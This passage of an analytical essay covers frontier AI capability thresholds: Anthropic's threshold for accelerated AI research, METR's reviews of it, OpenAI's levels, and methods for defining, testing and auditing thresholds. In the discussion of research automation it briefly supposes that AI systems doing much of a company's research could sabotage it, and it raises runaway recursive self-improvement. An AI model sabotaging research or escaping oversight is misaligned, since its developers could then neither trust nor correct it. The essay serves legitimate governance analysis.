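| 3.4, July 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research staff, or a doubled pace of progress that seems likely to accelerate further |

Version 3.0 replaced the threshold's description of a job with a measure of speed. Readers pointed out that the new wording could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities. It said on its website that this didn't significantly change the policy's substance, although the changelog for the same version mentions "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

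The difference between the two meanings is large. In an example from a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), computing power for training grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which gives a ninefold improvement. Doubling the pace of overall progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). If AI doubles the pace of work on algorithms but doesn't affect the supply of computing power, algorithms improve ninefold in a year and the total improvement is 27-fold (3 × 9). That equals only one and a half years of normal progress (9^1.5 = 27). To reach 81 without computing power growing faster than usual, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year, which is three times their normal pace.

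The current text has two routes, and either is enough. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is met if all of the following hold:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research.
- The pace must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such contributions, sustained over at least three generations of models.
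- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Three hypothetical cases illustrate the two comparisons. In all three, the fastest past rate of progress without AI help is 10 points a year on a capabilities index.

| Actual pace | Pace without AI help | Compared with no AI help | Compared with the past | Doubled on both? |
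|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 2× | 2× | Yes |
| 10 | 5 | 2× | 1× | No |
| 20 | 15 | 1.3× | 2× | No |

When Anthropic wrote version 3.4, it considered the second case, in which AI does half the work of keeping progress steady while other sources of progress run out. It decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might simply continue, and Anthropic wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement.

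That choice makes sense for a warning about speed. But in the second case AI systems would still be doing much of the company's research, which would give them opportunities to sabotage it. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, so the danger is covered only if the company applies that threshold properly.

### Why the old threshold became hard to rule out

Anthropic judged that neither Claude Opus 4.5 nor Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, but it found ruling this out increasingly difficult and subjective.

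As with the quick biology tests, passing was much less informative than failing. A model that passes separate research tasks might still be unable to choose a sensible experiment, notice after a week that it isn't working, and start again. When a model passes, assessors have to judge how much these other skills matter and how well the model performs them.

Anthropic partly avoided the problem when it launched Opus 4.5 by promising to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not that model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It wrote one for Opus 4.6. This was a good way to handle a doubtful case, because readers who disagreed about whether the model had crossed the threshold could still examine the argument about risk.

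Anthropic made a wider argument in its first Risk Report, also from February, that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on additional non-public material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published an original and an updated version in May because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. METR objected to the quality of the argument, so its review doesn't show that the risk was high.

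Version 3.0 took effect two weeks after the Opus 4.6 verdict and removed AI R&D-4. A later model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher without crossing any threshold for automated research, as long as it couldn't replace senior staff and the pace of progress hadn't doubled. Anthropic partly acknowledges this gap in the current policy, where it suggests that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding protections may be sensible.

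### The August report and METR's figures

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on August 14, 2026, covered the models the company had in mid-July. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company believed that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it was less confident in this conclusion than before because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

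Zinner quotes Anthropic as estimating from leading indicators an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". In the report, Anthropic was fairly confident that progress had sped up in 2025 for reasons other than AI, but thought its models had become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

METR then spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. On November 5 it published a review of the August report's section on automated research, along with a wider assessment. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the figures in the private version of the August report. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

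METR considered a crossing of the threshold by July 15 plausible, but most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic thought it less likely than not, according to Zinner.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This is the main figure from the wider assessment, for which METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Both 1.97 and 1.9 are slightly less than double, but the shortfall means little because the interval includes rates well below and well above the threshold.

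METR was confident that Anthropic hadn't sped up by expanding its training computation faster than before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Whether that is enough to meet the threshold depends on how one reads the policy. Suppose AI accounts for 60% of the extra speed and contributed nothing to the old rate. Progress without AI would then be 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.36 times the old rate, and the actual pace would be only 1.9 / 1.36 = 1.4 times that. Even if the pace had exactly doubled, it would have been only 1.43 times the rate without AI. On a strict reading of the first condition, both ratios are far from a doubling. An assessor who mainly compared the pace with the past, and asked only whether AI was a substantial cause, would find it very close to the threshold.

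The strict reading also makes the third condition unnecessary, because if progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI, AI is already responsible for half of it. Since Anthropic included a separate condition about causes, it may have meant something looser, but the text is unclear on this.

METR also asked employees how much more productive AI made them. Those using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, roughly double the figure staff had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. These were informal polls and interviews, and people may easily overestimate how much of their work they could not have done alone. Even so, the gap between 12 and 1.9 shows why Anthropic needed the clarification in version 3.1. If the threshold had concerned researchers' productivity, these self-reports would have put the company far beyond it.

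Other researchers can check little of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, so the redactions don't suggest that Anthropic changed those conclusions.

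### Twice as fast as what?

Any claim that progress has doubled depends on the period one compares it with. Epoch AI's public index shows how much. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, some 90% faster than before. That implies an earlier rate of

15 / 1.9 ≈ 8 points a year.

The best score then rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. This is twice the older rate of 8 points a year (16 / 8 = 2) and 7% more than the newer rate of 15 (16 / 15 = 1.07).

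Which baseline applies depends on the version of Anthropic's policy. Version 3.0 used progress from 2018 to 2024, which the older rate roughly approximates. The current version uses the fastest rate sustained over an extended period without significant AI contributions. Anthropic believes that progress sped up in 2025 for reasons other than AI contributions, so the newer rate would probably qualify. To double it, the industry would need to gain about 30 points a year instead of 16.

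Neither comparison can show that AI caused the change, because the index would rise in the same way if companies spent more on computing power, hired more researchers or discovered a better training method.

The public index also seems to conflict with METR's finding that recent progress was nearly twice as fast as progress from March 2024 to October 2025, which is roughly the newer baseline. But Epoch AI's figures cover the best released model from any company, while METR's cover Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos but otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks this explanation fails once the internal models are included.

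Faster progress at one company does not necessarily mean faster progress at the frontier as a whole, since Anthropic might have been catching up or releasing less of what it had. A regulator that can see only released models could therefore miss an acceleration inside a company for months.

### Met by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and Zinner traces how it revised its account of the threshold in the prospectus. In the original filing of October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened. The amended filing described the threshold as one that Anthropic "may imminently meet". On November 10 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

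| Date | Document | What it covers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic's Risk Report | Models up to mid-July | Acceleration below 2× |
| November 5 | METR's review | The same models | Crossing plausible; most researchers leaned against |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 system card | One released model | Not met, but uncertain |
| November 10 | Amended prospectus | Anthropic's overall pace and expected future models | Met |

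The last two verdicts are compatible because they concern different routes. Anthropic wrote in the system card that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing its research staff, so the model had not met the threshold by the first route. The determination in the prospectus relies on the word "expect" in the second route, since a company can expect the pace to double even if no single model meets the threshold.

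Counting expectations makes sense because benchmark scores measure finished models, so by the time they show a faster trend, the research behind it is over. A company that waits until the doubling is beyond dispute may therefore start preparing several models too late. Anthropic has admitted that it noticed an earlier acceleration late.

The drawback is that outsiders have much less to check. METR could examine the data on past progress, but Anthropic's redactions prevented it from describing some material, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic didn't identify the future models in the prospectus, or say how much acceleration it expected and when. The policy also doesn't specify how soon an expected doubling must come or how likely it must be. Two assessors could agree that there is a 40% chance of a doubled pace by January and a 75% chance by the following June, but still reasonably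 disagree about whether Anthropic expects a doubling.

It is also unclear whether the determination triggered Anthropic's limited duties to delay and to get outside review. Both duties apply to models that cross this threshold, but the second route concerns the speed of a whole research programme, and Anthropic met the threshold without naming a model that had crossed it. The duty to delay can also cover a model that Anthropic will develop "imminently", but nobody outside the company can tell whether the expected models are that close.

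### Reactions and a fourteen-day wait

Some observers thought the threshold had been crossed even before Anthropic's announcement. After reading her colleagues' assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed. The researchers who leaned the other way were judging the models of July 15, while the assessment covered developments up to October, so the two views don't necessarily conflict.

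Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In Mowshowitz's view, a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This assumes that nothing starts to slow progress. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. METR also found that people remained in control of the research and that AI contributed largely as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

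Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat quotes him as promising to report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy. On the eve of Anthropic's stock market debut on November 19, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Future of Life Institute condemned Anthropic's pursuit of recursive self-improvement in a statement on November 18. Its chair, Max Tegmark, accused the company of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while presenting self-improvement to investors as a competitive advantage.

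Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists the more concrete steps Dario Amodei announced on November 30 in his second essay on pacing the frontier. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest to improve security and alignment. It was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and related work, besides the dozens it had already moved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. It could still use the model for safety and security research during that time.

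Amodei asked legislators for a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. He also wanted authorities to be able to block training or deployment if a model reached a given capability level without matching protections. That would turn an if-then commitment into law and take the final decision away from the developer.

Critics dismissed the voluntary steps. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay and that the company decides what counts as safety research. It adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing. If that was the same delay, Anthropic decided on it before declaring the threshold met, so the declaration can't have caused it. Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators, who could partly answer the first objection by checking how the company uses each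 new model.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the most dangerous systems, so the waits would total 84 days. But the effect depends on how often new models appear. METR found that Anthropic had finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. If a new model appeared every six weeks, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of automated AI research for a third of the time. Researchers could still use the previous model, so progress would slow by much less than a third. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be far stronger, because at that pace Anthropic would finish a newer model before it could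 use the last one for this research.

### A shared test and OpenAI's levels

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold based on the rate of progress. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a way to quantify AI progress.
2. Establish a baseline trend.
3. Determine whether a model breaks the trend.

They believe the resulting threshold would cover the language used by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its main advantage is that auditors could apply one procedure to every company. But they would first have to agree on the baseline, because the second step involves choosing between 8 and 15 points a year. The procedure also gives a late warning. Suppose progress doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, and each model's score has a standard error of 3 points. After six months, the newest model will be 7.5 points above the old trend. The difference between two models' scores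 has a standard error of about 4.2 points, so a gap would have to exceed 8.3 points to be statistically significant. One comparison over six months could easily miss the doubling, whereas the 15-point gap after a year would be clear.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research, as shown by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. The lagging one is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for instance in four weeks, sustained for several months.

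OpenAI's Critical level thus requires progress to be five times as fast, while Anthropic's threshold requires it to be twice as fast. The 1.9-fold acceleration that Anthropic measured would fall far short of Critical, though the baselines differ. But if employees' estimates of their own productivity are even roughly right, Anthropic's best internal model would easily exceed High, since one good assistant could hardly make a researcher 12 times as productive.

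OpenAI fixes its baseline at 2024, which avoids some of the disputes about which trend to use. It also requires the pace to last for several months, which guards against mistaking one unusually good model for a lasting change. But at four weeks per generation, a company that waited three months for confirmation would have built three more generations in the meantime. OpenAI could avoid this delay only by relying on its leading indicator, which requires someone to judge whether an agent is better than the best human researchers.

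## How to write a threshold that can be applied the same way twice

Many of the disputes over tiers began with something the developer had not specified, such as how many systems count as "many", how much help is "significant", or which period "twice as fast" refers to. A developer can decide much of this before testing a model, starting with how much harm it will tolerate.

### From tolerable harm to a level of ability

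Koessler and colleagues derive a capability threshold by setting an acceptable level of risk, modelling how an AI system could lead to harm, and finding the level of ability at which the modelled risk exceeds that limit. For one kind of attack, the risk model can be the expected-harm formula introduced earlier, attempts × chance of success × harm per success. Suppose criminals attempt an attack 1,000 times a year and each success costs the victims $5 million. An AI model that raises the success rate from 2% to 3% adds $50 million of harm a year. A developer that tolerates only $30 million of added harm a year would set its threshold at the level of ability that raises the rate to 2.6%.

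The limit also needs a scope, because separate limits for each danger add up. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast), then replaced the three limits with a single one of about the same total size. An AI developer that allowed $30 million of harm from each of ten kinds of attack would be accepting $300 million overall. The limit needs a suitable time period as well, because a limit on harm within 12 months could miss a biological weapon that takes three years to build.

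No calculation can determine how much harm is acceptable. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits that range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. Expected harm is also the same for one attack that kills 1,000 people as for 1,000 attacks that kill one person each. Dutch nuclear regulators, however, give larger accidents more weight, making their limit 100 times stricter whenever the number of deaths rises tenfold.

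Companies have mostly not defined how much risk they would tolerate. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance.

### Why the method works better for hacking than for biology

Anterola and colleagues completed the calculation for cyberattacks, but only with assumed values. They started from an outside estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided this total among ten kinds of attack and chose their own values for how much AI would increase the damage from each.

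The hardest part is turning a test result into a chance of success in the real world. Claude Mythos Preview completed 60% of its attacks on the simulated corporate network, and Anterola and colleagues used that figure as the success rate for attacks on large companies. But when they multiplied separate estimates for each stage of such an attack, they got 8.4%. Using the lower figure would reduce their estimate of the added harm from these attacks from $18 billion a year to about $2.5 billion. They call the gap an open question and don't base their proposed threshold on the dollar figures. They do conclude that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year across the whole range of damage estimates, though this still depends on their other assumptions.

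*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a Bayesian network for this step. This is a diagram of linked variables in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that lead to it. For phishing, the variables might include how many messages criminals send, how convincing the messages are and how many the filters catch. When a new test shows that a model writes more convincing messages, an analyst updates that variable and recalculates the rest. The network shows which guesses affect the answer most, but it can't supply missing data.

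In biology nearly all the values would be guesses. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no useful count of attempts, no observed success rate for the whole process and no record of the harm. Experts can estimate a hypothetical attacker's chance of success at each stage, but nobody can check their estimates against real attacks. Anterola and colleagues also found no biological test that was still hard for the best models, validated by outsiders and broad enough to cover the whole process. They therefore set no minimum threshold.

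They did describe a possible threshold, which a model would cross if a simulation combining experts' estimates showed that the model multiplied the chance of a successful attack by more than a preset factor, such as two. The increase would have to come from help with the stages that currently stop attackers, such as acquiring materials and stabilising the agent. Models already help a great deal with planning, so counting that help would put nearly every strong model over the threshold without showing that an attack had become much more likely.

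### What to fix before testing

A developer has to describe its chosen level of ability so that another team could test for it. Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be clear, based on evidence and usable in practice, with quantities that show when a model is getting close. Some companies' thresholds partly meet this standard. Magic, a small AI developer, describes an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. Two teams could set up roughly the same test from that description. But the attacker must also have a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure, and Magic doesn't give a number for that chance.

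The table shows how a developer might tighten a threshold for cyberattacks. The wording on the right is invented.

| What to fix | Loose wording | Wording that another team could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Combination rule | "including by" | Either of two listed conditions is enough |
| Test | Attacks a company network | Completes all 32 steps on a named simulated network |
| Pass mark | "can" | Succeeds in at least 3 of 20 trials |
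| Elicitation | With suitable tools | 100 million tokens a trial, a named harness, no safety training, ten days of tuning |
| Baseline | "meaningful" help | Compared with people using the tools available at the end of 2022 |

The number of trials is easy to overlook. Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should trigger stronger safeguards once its rate of completed attacks on the simulated network is distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of a confidence interval (roughly the lowest rate that fits the results) is above zero. They fix the token budget and the harness, and want evaluators to register the number of trials beforehand. With the kind of interval they chose, the rule is equivalent to requiring at least one success, however many trials are run.

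Whether a model meets that rule depends heavily on how many trials are run. A model that completes 5% of its attacks has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten trials (1 − 0.95^10), and about a 92% chance in 50 trials. Two teams that each ran ten trials would agree on its tier only 52% of the time.

A developer could instead require the lower end of a 95% interval to be above 5%, which takes at least three successes in ten trials. GPT-5.5 succeeded twice, so it would miss this threshold. Mythos Preview would reach it with either of its published results, three out of ten in an earlier evaluation and six out of ten in a later one. Anterola and colleagues prefer zero because any other figure would have to be justified, and because no model in their data had completed the whole attack before 2026. Those are fair reasons, but the definition should then set the number of trials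 instead of leaving it to each evaluator.

Anthropic ran biological trials to measure how much its models help people write laboratory protocols. The ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, just short of a preset mark of 2. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues warn that both the rise towards 2 and the later decline may be noise, because the trials were small and Anthropic gave no uncertainty intervals.

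A developer can publish all these rules and still keep the test questions private, so that nobody trains a model on them.

### How sure to be before acting

Even a precise test leaves some doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold. The developer therefore needs a rule for how much doubt is enough to activate the safeguards. Let p be the chance that the model has crossed, C the cost of safeguards that turn out to be needless, and M the cost of missing a real crossing. Waiting has an expected cost of p × M, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Acting is cheaper when

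p > C / (C + M).

If missing a crossing is 19 times as bad as applying needless safeguards, the developer should act once the chance of a crossing exceeds 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should wait until the chance exceeds 50%.

Part of C is measurable. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds 20% overhead. At that rate, work that costs $50 million a year would cost $10 million to monitor, and the 5% rule would apply if a missed crossing cost $190 million. C would also include the cost of turning away legitimate users. M is much harder to estimate, and it should cover harm to everyone. A company that counts only its own losses will wait too long, and costly triggers also discourage it from declaring a crossing.

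The rule makes quick tests more useful than they first appear. In the earlier biology example, a model had a 20% chance of being dangerous before the test, about 1% if it failed and 24% if it passed. Both 20% and 24% are above 5%, so the safeguards should be on before the test and stay on if the model passes, even though passing proves little. Only a failed test would justify leaving them off, which gives the developer a reason to test properly.

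A developer can act on this rule without claiming to know which tier the model is in. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra before settling on a label. It also planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It was sensible to decide on the safeguards and the label separately, but OpenAI published no probability at which it would act, so nobody can check whether it will apply the same standard to the next model.

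Two assessors who accept the 5% rule may still disagree if one estimates 4% and the other 6%. But they would be disagreeing about the evidence, since they have already agreed on how cautious to be.

### A buffer between tests

How large a buffer a developer needs depends on how fast its models improve and how often it tests them. If ability doubles every d months and the developer tests every t months, ability grows between tests by a factor of

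2^(t/d).

Suppose a developer measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, and that length doubles every four months. If the developer tests every six months, the length grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, between tests. For a threshold set at a task that takes a skilled person 40 hours, the alarm should go off at about 14 hours (40 / 2.8). A model just below the alarm at one test would then reach the threshold only at the next.

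If the developer also needs two months to prepare its safeguards, the buffer has to cover eight months of progress, which means a factor of four and an alarm at ten hours. The result is sensitive to the assumed pace of progress. With a doubling every three months instead of four, six months of progress alone would require a factor of four.

The drawback of a buffer is that protections start early. In the simplest version, with no preparation time, they would start up to six months before the crossing, or about three months on average. More frequent tests shorten this early period. Testing every three months would need a buffer of only 1.7.

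The calculation assumes smooth growth. A new training method could cause a sudden jump in ability between scheduled tests, so the developer should also test after any large change to the model. The calculation also assumes that the developer can measure the dangerous ability on a scale where doubling is meaningful. This is easier for software work, which can be measured by task length, than for help with a biological weapon.

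### Rating the same model more than once

The only direct way to test whether a threshold gives consistent results is to have several teams apply it to the same model, each doing its own elicitation and testing instead of scoring the same transcripts. High accuracy on each feature doesn't guarantee consistent tiers, since assessors who judge each of six features correctly 90% of the time may agree on the tier only half the time.

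The developer should publish both the majority verdict and how often pairs of teams agreed. Suppose six teams rate a model, and five place it at Critical and one at High. Ten of the 15 possible pairs agree, or 67%. If the split is four to two, only seven pairs agree, or 47%. The majority verdict would be the same in both cases, but the second result would suggest that the definition needs work.

Koessler and colleagues suggest another safeguard for risk estimates. To estimate how much a model increases the danger of a biological attack, a company could ask different experts about different stages, such as acquiring the materials or releasing the weapon, instead of asking each expert about the total increase. An expert who sees only one stage would find it harder to steer the total towards the result the company wants.

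Repeated rating also helps when tests change. A developer can keep the weights of a few older models and run both the old test and its replacement on them. Here is an invented example:

| Reference model | Old test (pass mark 60) | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 10 |
| B | 58 | 31 |
| C | 74 | 52 |

Model C was above the old threshold and model B was below it, so a new pass mark between 32 and 52 would keep every reference model in its tier. If the developer chose 65, model C would drop a tier even though the model had not changed. That might be right if the old test had overestimated the danger, but readers would see that the standard had moved. When Google DeepMind recalibrated its biological alert threshold for Gemini 3 Pro, rating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think again under the recalibrated threshold would have shown whether the difference came from the models or the threshold.

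Developers should log each change to a definition, with the old wording, the new wording, the reason and any reference models that change tier. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time. Without a log that gives reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards. Before a new definition takes effect, the developer should use the old one to finish rating any model already under assessment.

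### Who decides

In all the cases so far, the company that built the model also decided its tier. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that independent auditors should verify companies' safety claims, with secure access to confidential information. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can provide:

- AAL-1 is the peak of current practice and their recommended starting point for frontier AI.
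- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, makes them less dependent on the company's own statements and looks at the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

An auditor that depends on a developer for its income may hesitate to put that developer's model in a higher tier. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose a supervisory body, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

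They recommend that audit findings lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, which can happen within days or weeks. A verdict that a model is below a threshold would then expire if the developer trained the model further or gave it better tools. They also recommend that auditors be able to set their own measures and criteria instead of only checking the ones the company picked. This protects against a company that chooses easy tests, but two auditors with different criteria may reach different verdicts on the same model. It would be safer to fix the definition and pass mark for everyone and let auditors add their own tests.

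Auditors can leave regulators to decide how much harm is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to do that, because the public bears much of the risk. A regulator could reasonably set the tolerable harm and decide how to weigh the two mistakes against each other, while an auditor rates the model and the developer supplies the safeguards. Regulators would need considerable expertise to check the risk estimates, and few have it yet.

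### What companies have tried

| Proposal | Experience so far |
|---|---|
| Derive the threshold from a limit on harm | Anterola and colleagues did this for cyberattacks with assumed values |
| Fix tests in advance | Anthropic did so in its first policy, then switched to written cases |
| Act at a stated probability | Companies have acted when they couldn't rule out a crossing, but without publishing a probability |
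| Set the size of the buffer | Anthropic required a sixfold buffer and later dropped it; Google DeepMind doesn't give the size of its own |
| Publish agreement between assessors | Psychiatrists have done it; none of the AI companies discussed here appears to have |
| Re-rate reference models when tests change | The UK's AI Security Institute has run successive models on one simulated network, but no company appears to have checked its tiers this way |
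| Log every change | Several companies keep changelogs, with important omissions |
| Let an outsider decide | METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports, but Anthropic made the determinations |

Fixed tests and a numerical buffer are the only proposals in the table that a company adopted in full and then abandoned. In both cases Anthropic found that it couldn't predict its models' progress or keep its tests current. This is evidence against setting numbers once and leaving them for years. It is weaker evidence against numbers that a developer openly revises by comparison with reference models, which nobody seems to have tried.

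Shared thresholds are still only proposals, although Anterola and colleagues have applied their rate-of-progress test to Mythos Preview. They found progress at 2.7 times the baseline rate, below their threshold of five times. OpenAI wants developers to agree on common limits, starting with a check on how well people can monitor a model. But its proposal does not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary.

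### The case against fixed thresholds

Some developers have moved away from fixed thresholds towards a written argument about a model's overall risk. Their best reason is that a mistake in a threshold's definition can go unnoticed until a model meets it. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, taken "at face value", covered "many models already". It thought this very literal reading didn't match the risk it had in mind, so it judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold. Applying the text mechanically would have required Anthropic to declare the threshold crossed, which it thought was misleading.

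Definitions also become outdated. Much of the framework that OpenAI is rewriting dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. An assessment based on argument can also consider who will have access to the model, how good the safeguards are and what defenders gain from the model.

The main objection is that an argued assessment binds a company less. By April 2026, Anthropic's policy called for "a compelling argument" that a model doesn't significantly increase the chance of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe, with the evidence for each model to be given in its system card. A company that has already built a model has strong reasons to find such an argument compelling. Stelling and colleagues found similar discretion across the industry, where policies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate"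 to qualify major decisions like pausing development.

The Opus 4.7 case supports this objection too. Anthropic set aside the literal wording of its threshold and rewrote it the following month, so nobody outside the company could have predicted the verdict from the policy. Anthropic may have been right about the risk. But if a company can depart from its wording whenever it thinks the wording is mistaken, the threshold constrains it only when it already agrees with that wording.

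The two approaches can be combined, as they are in British nuclear safety. Regulators there class some levels of risk as unacceptable and others as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This middle standard, which critics call vague, applies only between fixed limits.

A capability threshold could work the same way. On the simulated network, for instance, a model that completed no attacks in 20 trials would need only ordinary safeguards, and one that completed six or more would need the strongest. A model that completed one to five would get the strongest safeguards by default, and the developer could remove them only if an outside assessor accepted a written argument that they were unnecessary. Assessors would still disagree about some models in the middle range, but the safeguards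 would stay on in the meantime.
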